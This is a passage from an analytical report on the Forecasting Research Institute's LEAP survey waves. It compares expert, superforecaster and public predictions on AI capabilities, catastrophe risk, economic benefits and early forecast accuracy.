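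The experts' first forecast implies that the horizon would double about every seven months, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours is 1.2 doublings and there were 8.4 months between the opening of the survey and the end of the year. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours is another 1.2 doublings, which they expected to take three to four years.

| Group | Best horizon by the end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
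|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 85 to 93 months |

All three groups expected rapid growth in 2026 and slower growth afterwards, but they disagreed about how much slower. The experts' forecasts imply that doubling would then take at least four times as long. One argument for a slowdown is that long tasks give a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from. But many panelists may have extended the recent trend for the first question and relied on a general sense of caution for the second, without checking whether the two answers were consistent.

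On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and within half an hour of the other two forecasts. If the horizon had kept doubling every seven months, it would have reached eight hours early in 2027, so even the superforecasters' date implied some slowdown.

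### What AI will do to people

FRI also asked whether AI will be good or bad for the United States over the next 20 years, and whether it will make people better or worse at several things.

| View | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall effect will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will get better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
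| People will get better at making difficult decisions | 58.3% | – | 36.9% |
| People will get worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

The public is less hopeful than the experts about most of this. Among the public, 39% expect people to get worse at making difficult decisions, slightly more than expect them to get better. Experts and the public agree only about relationships, where about two thirds of each group expect harm. The experts' view of relationships is consistent with their forecast that 30% of adults will turn to AI for company every day by 2040.

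These answers are opinions, closer to an ordinary poll than to the rest of LEAP. No rule could establish in 2046 whether AI's effect was "somewhat positive", so FRI can't score them. The superforecasters' figures are also imprecise because they come from only 53 people. The 69.8% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, so their lead over the experts on the first question could be due to chance. Someone can also expect AI to be very good for the country without expecting it to change much. Superforecasters were the most positive group even though their expected level on the Technological Richter Scale was below the experts'.

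### Do superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts?

In the eighth wave, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both eight-hour software tasks and AGI. The two-year difference on software tasks is more striking because both dates are in the near future. The three-year difference on AGI is small compared with the 26 years between the experts' 25% and 75% dates. Both groups gave AGI the same chance of arriving this century.

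However, superforecasters now give AGI a much higher probability than they did in 2022. In that year's tournament, FRI asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar, in an article written with FRI, reports that superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and experts gave it 45.5%. The LEAP forecasts imply about 40% by 2047 for superforecasters and about 40% by 2050 for experts. The superforecasters' probability has roughly doubled while the experts' has stayed about the same, so the gap of 25 percentage points has almost disappeared.

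This comparison is loose because Bostrom's opinion is not a vote of the panel. The 2022 experts also included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease. But the change is large and in the same direction as the superforecasters' rise on the Technological Richter Scale.

That doesn't make superforecasters more bullish than experts in general. They most clearly expect faster progress on METR's time horizons and on ForecastBench, where they gave the earliest date for AI beating superforecasters' own record. Both are tests of software with regularly published results, so forecasters can extend the trend. Superforecasters may trust such trends more than experts do, or they may have reacted more to the latest scores.

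Superforecasters have been more cautious than experts about how quickly AI will spread. Their forecast for driverless cars in 2030 was less than half the experts', and FRI did not repeat that question in the eighth wave. It did repeat the question on AI's effect on society, and superforecasters' forecasts were still slightly below the experts'. In the separate survey of economic effects, superforecasters also gave more weight to slower AI progress than the AI experts did, according to *How fast is AI going to develop?*. At most, the eighth wave supports the conclusion that superforecasters' forecasts have caught up with the experts' on AGI and passed them on software tests.

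## Wave 9 onwards: risks, benefits and later rounds

When the Forecasting Research Institute launched LEAP, it said that it usually studied catastrophic risk in separate projects with specialists, but that later waves would include some questions about it. The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was mostly about risk. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the main results.

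### The death of a tenth of humanity

FRI defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths. By comparison, the Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population.

FRI asked panelists about catastrophes from any cause and about those directly caused by AI. It also asked them to suppose that AI progress by 2030 is slow, with AI just a capable assistant to human workers, or rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

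| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe from any cause, if progress is rapid | – | – | 15% |

FRI says the risk is roughly five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 it is more than twelve times as high. The larger ratio doesn't mean much, because it depends on a forecast of 0.08%, or one in 1,250, and hardly anyone can say why a risk should be that low and not one in 500.

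Optimists and pessimists agreed in their rationales that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would be large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into acting.

FRI also calculated what share of the total catastrophic risk each panelist forecast for this century comes from AI. The median expert's share was 67% if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. If the median expert's 2% risk of an AI catastrophe in the slow scenario is 30% of the total, the total would be nearly 7%. The risk from other causes would then be about 5% in both scenarios. So experts don't seem to expect rapid progress to do much to protect people from pandemics or nuclear war, although subtracting medians gives only a rough estimate.

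Panelists who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming part of every route to catastrophe. Those who gave it a small share thought the other dangers were serious enough on their own. Part of the disagreement may be about labels. If a government used AI to plan a nuclear strike, one panelist might attribute the deaths to AI and another to nuclear weapons.

### What it means to suppose rapid progress

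The 10% in the table is a conditional forecast, the chance of an AI catastrophe if rapid progress happens. It doesn't measure how likely rapid progress is, so a panelist who considers rapid progress almost impossible can still answer 10%.

To get an overall forecast, we multiply the risk in each scenario by the chance of that scenario and add up the results. FRI's summary gives no figure for moderate progress, but the risk presumably lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. As rough weights, we can use the shares of votes that experts expected in the first wave (28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid), though those were not really probabilities. The overall chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 then comes to somewhere between 4% and 8%, so quoting only the 2% or the 10% would misrepresent what the median expert expects.

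Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. If progress is moderate, no one can test the forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios against what happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that prediction markets have the same problem and must refund bets when the condition isn't met.

Conditional forecasts also don't isolate cause and effect, as the ninth wave's question on cybercrime shows. In 2025, Americans told the FBI they had lost nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime, about twice the $10.3 billion reported in 2022. The median expert expects these losses to keep growing in both scenarios.

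| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress by 2030 is slow | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| If AI progress by 2030 is rapid | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

The forecasts for 2026 already differ by $6 billion. AI's capabilities in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, but if progress by 2030 is rapid, panelists can infer that AI was probably already improving quickly in 2026.

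The same thing can happen with catastrophes. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of an arms race between great powers. She thinks rapid AI progress is 40% likely with an arms race and 10% likely without one. She puts the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 10% with an arms race and 1% without one, however fast AI improves. An arms race would then be 80% likely if progress is rapid and 40% likely if it isn't. Her conditional forecasts of a catastrophe would be 8.2% if progress is rapid and 4.6% if it isn't, even though she thinks AI progress has no effect on the risk.

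This is an extreme case, and most panelists clearly think AI itself is dangerous. FRI claims only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. A government that slowed AI down shouldn't expect to cut the risk by the full difference between the two rows.

The cybercrime forecasts are also lower than they look. If losses kept doubling every three years, as they roughly did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $84 billion in 2031. Even if AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects less than that and gives a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more. Many panelists cited deepfakes and personalised scam messages as reasons for higher losses, and those with high forecasts thought that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Panelists evidently either didn't think AI would speed up the recent trend or expected the trend to weaken for other reasons.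 The figures cover only reported losses, which could also rise if more victims come forward.

### Has the gap of 2022 closed?

FRI's 2022 tournament used the same threshold for a catastrophe, the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The median AI expert there gave AI a 12% chance of causing one by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 2.13%. The experts' median for human extinction from AI was 3%, higher than the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe. Superforecasters were more worried about nuclear weapons than AI, giving them a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100. They put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%.

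LEAP's experts seem less worried than the tournament's were. Their overall forecast of perhaps 4% to 8% and their 10% for the rapid scenario are both below the tournament experts' 12%. The difference is probably due more to who took part than to any change of mind. The tournament's AI experts specialised in the subject and had agreed to spend months on existential risk. Then 51% of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and those who found the subject most urgent may have been the most likely to stay. LEAP includes many economists and gives less weight to people with ties to effective altruism.

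The two studies also asked for forecasts differently. Participants in 2022 gave an overall probability, while LEAP's panelists had to imagine particular levels of AI progress. Describing a world in which AI can do everything may itself make disaster easier to picture.

FRI's summary of the ninth wave gives no superforecaster medians for either kind of catastrophe, so it is harder to tell whether experts' and superforecasters' forecasts still differ widely. The indirect evidence is mixed.

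One reason to expect a smaller gap is that superforecasters now expect AGI about as soon as experts do, which should affect their view of the risk. In 2022, their forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 more than quadrupled when FRI asked them to suppose that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive, so their original forecasts were low partly because they doubted that it would.

But their new AGI dates alone can't close the gap, so the two groups could now agree about when AGI will come and still disagree about whether it will kill people. The eighth wave suggests that their probability of AGI by mid-century has roughly doubled since 2022. If they think AGI would be as dangerous as they did then, their estimate of the risk can at most have doubled too. Doubling would raise it from 2.13% to about 4%, which is roughly a third of what the tournament's AI experts said and near the bottom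 of the range for LEAP's experts, who were less worried to begin with.

### Smaller disasters and how governments respond

The panel considers a smaller disaster far more likely. FRI asked for the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |
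| Year with a 25% chance, if it happens | 2031 | 2031 | – |
| Year with a 50% chance, if it happens | 2035 | 2035 | – |

Here superforecasters gave the higher number, by 8 percentage points. The difference may be due to chance, but their forecast shows that they don't dismiss every danger from AI. Their low forecasts in 2022 were for unprecedented events, whereas accidents that kill 50 people happen every year. A single airliner crash can kill several times as many, and one caused by AI would be enough to meet FRI's definition.

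The dates are also conditional, this time on the event occurring by 2050. The overall chance is about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and 18% and 35% for superforecasters.

Panelists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, such as power grids. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. People could disagree about whether several of these count as AI-driven events, such as a strike that an AI system recommended and an officer approved. The two thresholds also differ greatly in size, and an event that killed 50 people could qualify even if it cost very little.

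The public's 35% is about half the superforecasters' figure, although in the eighth wave the public was more pessimistic than either group about AI's overall effect on the country. The public may worry more about jobs and relationships than about failing power grids.

A disaster of this kind could lead governments to restrict AI. FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both give a 50% chance that this happens by 2030. The median expert gives a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

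Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had already arrived. They also pointed to Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which gives the EU new powers from August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that governments have less reason to step in when companies restrain themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

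Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This drastic order doesn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. The question is so narrow that governments could become very strict with AI companies without meeting its criteria, as the panelists who gave later dates had predicted.

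### Authoritarian government

FRI also asked how many of the ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit will class as authoritarian in its Democracy Index. It currently classes two that way, China and Russia. When the question sets no condition about AI, the median expert and superforecaster both expect the number to stay about the same through 2040.

Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that four or more of the top ten countries will be authoritarian by 2040, and a 5% chance that five or more will be. FRI presents the first figure as a one-in-four chance that two of today's eight democracies in the top ten (the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada) will become authoritarian. Panelists with high forecasts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought that AI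 makes the political future harder to predict, and that most of the added possibilities are less democratic.

A 25% chance of losing two such democracies in 14 years is alarming, but the published figures don't show how much of that risk comes from AI. The unconditional forecast is a median, while the forecast for rapid progress comes from the pessimistic end of the range. An expert who expects two authoritarian states can also see a substantial chance of four, whatever happens with AI. To measure AI's effect, FRI would have to publish the same percentile for both cases. If FRI counts the largest economies as of 2040, the number of authoritarian states could also rise because one overtakes Canada or Italy.

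### The tenth wave

After the wave on risk, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran one on AI's benefits from 16 June to 7 July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* presents the results. Searches in early December 2026 found no summary of a later wave, though several have probably taken place if FRI has kept to its monthly schedule.

The summaries of waves 9 and 10 do not report that FRI repeated any earlier question, so the Technological Richter Scale question is still the only one with published answers from the same people at two different times. The catastrophe question comes closest, since FRI reused it from the 2022 tournament, but FRI asked different people.

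| Median expert's forecast | Recent level | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 | About 2% a year | – | 5% |
| Economic growth in emerging and developing economies in 2050 | 4.4% (2025) | – | Close to 6% |

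Experts expected the three diseases to cause over a million fewer deaths a year if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but they predicted a smaller difference. Many panelists doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, because people die of these diseases mainly where health systems are weak and poverty is widespread. Several thought that AI could still save lives by making those regions richer.

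The forecasts of life expectancy are more modest than they first appear. FRI uses period life expectancy, which is how long a newborn would live on average if that year's death rates never changed. It rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, and the forecast covers another 77 years. In the scenario where AI equals or surpasses the best humans, the median expert expects a gain of 16 years, only three more than the country gained without such AI. In the slow scenario, the expected gain is less than half the past one. Much of the past gain came from preventing deaths in childhood, which a country can do only once, so even a smaller gain could be a considerable achievement.

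Panelists also disagreed about who would benefit. Many expected the gains to go mostly to people with higher incomes, while optimists thought AI would help treat the main causes of death in ways most Americans could afford. Others pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer, so the United States could add several years to its life expectancy just by catching up.

A median life expectancy forecast of 95 is compatible with a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the same scenario. The median is a panelist's middle value, not an average of good and bad outcomes, so it can still be 95 when most of the futures she imagines contain no disaster.

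FRI concludes that developing economies would gain less from rapid progress than advanced ones. Growth in advanced economies would more than double, while growth in developing economies would rise only to about the rate they reached in the 2000s. Developing economies would double in size relative to advanced ones in about 30 years at the recent growth rates in the table, but in over 70 years if advanced economies grew at 5% and developing ones at 6%. Some panelists feared that AI would close off the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from farms into more productive jobs, and that robots would bring factories back to rich countries.

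The 5% for advanced economies is higher than the growth Karger and colleagues' respondents expected in their rapid scenario, which was at most about 4%, but the studies surveyed different people. The median expert also gives a 10% chance that growth in 2050 will be at least 10% in advanced economies, and a 10% chance that it will be at least 11% in developing ones.

### What AI is worth to people

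Economists sometimes measure the value of a free or cheap service by asking how much money people would want for giving it up. FRI asked panelists to predict the average answer among American adults who use chatbots. The median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted about $450 for giving up AI for a month in 2026, without assuming any particular pace of AI progress. For 2030, both medians rise to $1,500 a month if progress is rapid.

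The first figure comes to $5,400 a year. In experiments from 2019, people wanted $17,530 a year to give up search engines, $8,414 for email and $3,648 for digital maps. FRI warns that these amounts aren't directly comparable with its own, partly because its survey offered people higher sums.

The average is also a poor guide to how much a typical user values AI. If nine people would give up AI for $50 a month and a tenth person would want $4,050, the average is $450, far more than most of them would require. Panelists with high forecasts expected a growing minority to depend on AI for their work and demand very large sums to give it up, while those with low forecasts expected the average to fall as more casual users joined. The average could therefore fall even if AI became more useful to every existing user.

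Forecasters expect almost none of this to make people more satisfied with their lives. FRI used the Gallup World Poll, in which people around the world rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025 and had barely moved in over a decade. Across the scenarios FRI asked about, most of the median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 or 5.6, and none was above 6.1.

Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the Covid-19 pandemic had shifted the global average much. Some expected the wealth from AI to go to a few people, and some feared a "crisis in human purpose" if machines did most of the work.

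People's lives could also improve without the score rising. The top of the ladder is the best life a person can imagine for themselves, and that may change as AI improves. Someone whose illness becomes curable might rate her life no higher than before if she also now expects a longer and richer one.

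## How the forecasts have fared so far

The first dates in LEAP's questions passed at the end of 2025, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) can already score some of the forecasts. Searches found no report of accuracy scores, and FRI's summary of the tenth wave, from the summer of 2026, contains none. The table below therefore compares median forecasts with the latest figures informally, without the adjustments for difficulty that FRI will make before it awards prizes.

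| Question | Median expert's forecast | Date | Latest value | Source of latest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, best score | 31% | End of 2025 | 40.7% | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, best score | 75% | End of 2030 | 94% (September 2026) | Todd |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 14% | 2026 | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | 33% | End of 2030 | At least 33% | Forecasting Research Institute |
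| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours 24 minutes | End of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes (8 May 2026) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| US work hours assisted by AI | About 4% (most panelists) | End of 2025 | 5.7% | Todd |
| US work hours assisted by AI | 18% | End of 2030 | 5.7% (end of 2025) | Todd |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 20% | End of 2030 | 0.27% (late 2024) | Murphy and colleagues |
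| US electricity used for AI | 7% | 2030 | About 1% (survey baseline) | Murphy and colleagues |
| Private investment in AI worldwide | $260 billion | 2030 | $130 billion (2024) | Murphy and colleagues |

The values in the last three rows are the starting points from the original survey. They show how far each measure has to go to reach its forecast, but they can't yet be used to judge whether the forecasts are accurate.

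### Tests of what AI can do

The best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was nearly ten points above the median expert's forecast. Experts had expected the score to rise 12 points from the 19% already reached, but it rose about 22.

The 421 people who entered the AI Digest newsletter's forecasting contest for 2025 came closer, with a median forecast of 40%, according to Epoch AI. Part of their advantage may have come from a higher starting point, because the contest listed a score of 24% after OpenAI's o3 model came out. They were also unusually bullish about AI, yet their median was too low on a test of cybersecurity (62% forecast, 82% actual) and one of using a computer (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). It was too high on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

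The bigger surprise on FrontierMath came in 2026. By September the best score had reached 94%, according to Todd, who is on the LEAP panel. That is well above the median expert's forecasts of 55% for the end of 2027 and 75% for the end of 2030. Both forecasts are for the highest score any model has reached, which can't go down, so both will turn out too low unless FRI's official figure is much lower than Todd's. The two figures may differ somewhat because FRI's rule allows for changed or leaked problems.

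OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the fourth wave closed. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher. A score of 33% is more than double the experts' forecast for 2026 and equals their forecast for the end of 2030. FRI concluded that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" how fast the best AI systems are improving, and noted that experts and superforecasters had made the same mistake on three tests in the 2022 tournament.

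That was a strong conclusion to draw from a test with only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on FRI's summary noted that the four best earlier models had solved only one problem each but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added just two to the problems that some model could already solve. Its fivefold lead over any one of those models therefore overstates the progress.

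Todd gives a much higher score for the same test, 53% by the end of 2025, though he and FRI may be using different sets of problems. On a set of 15, 53% would be eight problems, and a model with a 14% chance of solving each one would solve at least eight less than once in 2,000 attempts. If Todd's figure is right, luck can't explain the experts' error. FrontierMath is much larger, and its 2026 results support FRI's conclusion better than the five programming problems did.

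The forecasts for METR's time horizon are too recent to judge well. Before the survey closed, the record was already close to the experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for the end of the year. At the pace those forecasts implied, the record would pass both in June. This date is only a rough guide, because the record jumps when a company releases a better model. Todd had forecast six hours for the end of the year and thought in October that the forecast was on track. Some panelists may have answered after seeing the May result, so a close forecast would be less impressive than one made a year ahead.

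Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low, and they may apply to other panelists too. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether this would last. He often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how quickly low scores can rise. While scores are low, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much improvement as going from 2% to 4%, but a forecaster can easily expect another two-point gain and predict 12%. This mistake would matter a lot on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the best models initially solved one problem in 15.

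### Use at work, revenue and the economy

Todd reports that most panelists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work at the end of 2025, and that the true figure was 5.7%. Panelists seem to have guessed too low again, possibly because FRI showed them a baseline of 2.0%, which Murphy and colleagues have since replaced with 4.1%.

A forecaster who saw the 2.0% baseline and answered 4% expected the share to double. If Todd's 5.7% is comparable with the revised baseline of 4.1%, the share grew by about 40%. The panel would then have overestimated growth, and its forecast would have been too low only because the original baseline was too low. The 40% figure is rough because the revised baseline is the midpoint of a wide range.

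The experts' forecast of 18% for 2030 still looks reasonable. The share will reach about 13% by the end of 2030 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, or about 25% if it keeps growing by the same proportion.

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have clearly been too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had reached $100 billion by July. (Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate.) The AI Digest's entrants missed by more, expecting $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, while Epoch AI puts the result at $30.4 billion.

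An outdated baseline also contributed to the error on revenue. The contest gave the companies' revenue as $4.7 billion, using an August figure for OpenAI, when the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many entrants expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only about $19 billion, so the baseline explains only a small part of the error on revenue, though it could account for the whole error on work hours.

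Most forecasters expected AI to have little visible effect on economic growth or employment by now. Todd, who expected the same, finds that they have been right. This was an easier forecast, because they only had to predict that nothing unusual would happen.

Forecasters seem to underestimate what AI can do, but they have judged only some of its effects on the world about right. Their forecasts for the two largest effects, on growth and jobs, have held up, and AI's use at work may have grown more slowly than they expected. But AI revenue has far exceeded their forecasts, even though AI assists with a small share of working hours.

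Some of the contrast may also come from how the questions are defined. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro count the best score by any model, so one company's success is enough to beat the forecast. The share of work hours is an average over the whole workforce, so most people would have to change how they work before it could rise far. An unexpected improvement in AI would therefore show up much sooner in test scores than in work hours.

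### The Navier–Stokes claim

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem that press reports had linked to Google DeepMind. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it. Mathematicians had not formally validated the result as of late October, and Todd warns that validation could take several years.

If the proof is correct, it came much sooner than almost anyone expected. The median expert on the LEAP panel had put the chance at 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by 2040, which suggests an even chance by about 2038. Todd's forecast for 2027 was 7%, which he now calls "woefully off". He also cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a later median date, about 2054, for AI solving a major open problem of this kind.

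A correct proof may not be enough to settle FRI's question. The requirement that people would probably not have produced the proof without AI should be easy to meet if a model found it largely on its own, and harder if mathematicians guided the model closely. Many panelists also assumed that the question could not be settled until the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded the prize, which it does only after waiting at least two years.

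If those panelists read the question correctly, the waiting period can't end before September 2028, and the answer for the end of 2027 will be "no" even if the proof is correct. The answer for 2030 is uncertain because the institute may take longer than its minimum, but the 2040 date leaves plenty of time.

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 earns 0.01 if the answer is "no" and 0.81 if it is "yes". A delay in awarding the prize could therefore give the panel one of its best scores for a forecast that missed a major event in the history of AI. The rule for this question matters to anyone using LEAP's accuracy scores to judge what panelists understood about AI.

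The question about governments restricting AI shows how much the rules for resolving a question matter, because the American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 did not count. The question remains open, and the Forecasting Research Institute said it would watch what governments did about GPT-5.6 and similar models.

### Experts against superforecasters

Almost none of the results so far can show which group forecasts AI better. On METR's time horizon, for example, the two groups' median forecasts are six minutes apart. If the record at the end of 2026 is six hours, the experts will have missed by 2 hours 36 minutes and the superforecasters by 2 hours 30 minutes.

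ForecastBench may be the first test to show whether the experts or the superforecasters were more accurate, because the superforecasters expected AI to beat their own score on it by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. In July 2026, FRI announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes the same analysis as showing that AI had matched the superforecasters themselves.

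Parity here means that the difference between the scores is not statistically significant, so the superforecasters could still be slightly better. But if the best AI systems are as good as the superforecasters, and a system needs only to beat their adjusted score, one could do so at any time with a little luck. If that happens in 2026 or 2027, both groups' medians will have been too late, but the superforecasters' will have been closer.

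AI systems have also done well in open contests. One won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, on 5 September 2026, and others came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with a company that builds AI forecasters, describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons with people. These results can't settle FRI's question, which is only about ForecastBench.

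If the superforecasters won on a test they know so well, that would not show that they are better at predicting AI in general, especially since Todd found that they had underestimated progress more than the experts.

Driverless cars will provide a better test because the two groups disagreed so much about them. The experts forecast that driverless cars would make up 7% of ride-hailing trips at the end of 2027, up from 0.27% in late 2024. For that to happen, the share has to almost triple every year, reaching about 2.4% at the end of 2026. The superforecasters forecast 2% for 2027, which requires the share to double every year, reaching about 1% at the end of 2026. Growth may not be that even, but a 2026 share close to either number would be the first real evidence on the groups' largest disagreement about adoption.

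### Why an early count finds too many underestimates

A forecast of the best test score by 2030 can turn out to be too low as early as 2026, but we can't know it was too high until 2030 is over. Suppose FRI asked ten such questions, and the panel's forecasts ended up too low on five and too high on five, as we would expect from good forecasters. By 2026, models might already have beaten two or three of the low forecasts, while the high ones would still look possible. Anyone counting the errors at that point would find only underestimates and think the panel always underestimated AI.

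The fairest comparisons are therefore for forecasts whose dates have passed, which in the table are those for FrontierMath and work hours at the end of 2025. The panel's forecasts were too low on both, but the faulty baseline may explain the error on work hours. For measures that can fall as well as rise, passing the forecast early doesn't show that the forecast was too low. If private investment reached $260 billion in 2026 and an AI bubble then burst, the experts' forecast for 2030 could still be too high.

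As in the 2022 tournament, results on different tests also tend to move together, so the high scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro may largely reflect one development that panelists missed. Still, the size of the FrontierMath error also suggests that they underestimate progress on such tests, since the best score passed the 2030 forecast more than four years early. The tournament's forecasters also underestimated progress, but they made their forecasts before ChatGPT was released. LEAP's panelists had seen almost three years of rapid progress since that release, and many still expected too little.

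Individual panelists are even harder to judge this early. Todd counts three of his five LEAP forecasts as inside the ranges he gave and two as much too low. If his ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as LEAP's usually do, a well-calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five outcomes to fall inside, so his record is about as good as expected. Some of those questions, however, have not yet reached their dates.

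Todd also compares forecasters with the heads of AI companies, whose predictions were far bolder than those of LEAP's median expert. He finds that the company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. He isn't a neutral judge, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he says his own predictions from that time were too slow. Test scores have so far been closer to what the leaders expected. This doesn't settle their main disagreement with the panel, about when AI will be able to do nearly all human work.

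Early evidence from the AI Digest's contest suggests that FRI may not learn much from the longer-run views of its most accurate panelists. Epoch AI compared entrants who expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030 with those who expected it later. The second group's forecasts for 2025 were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant.
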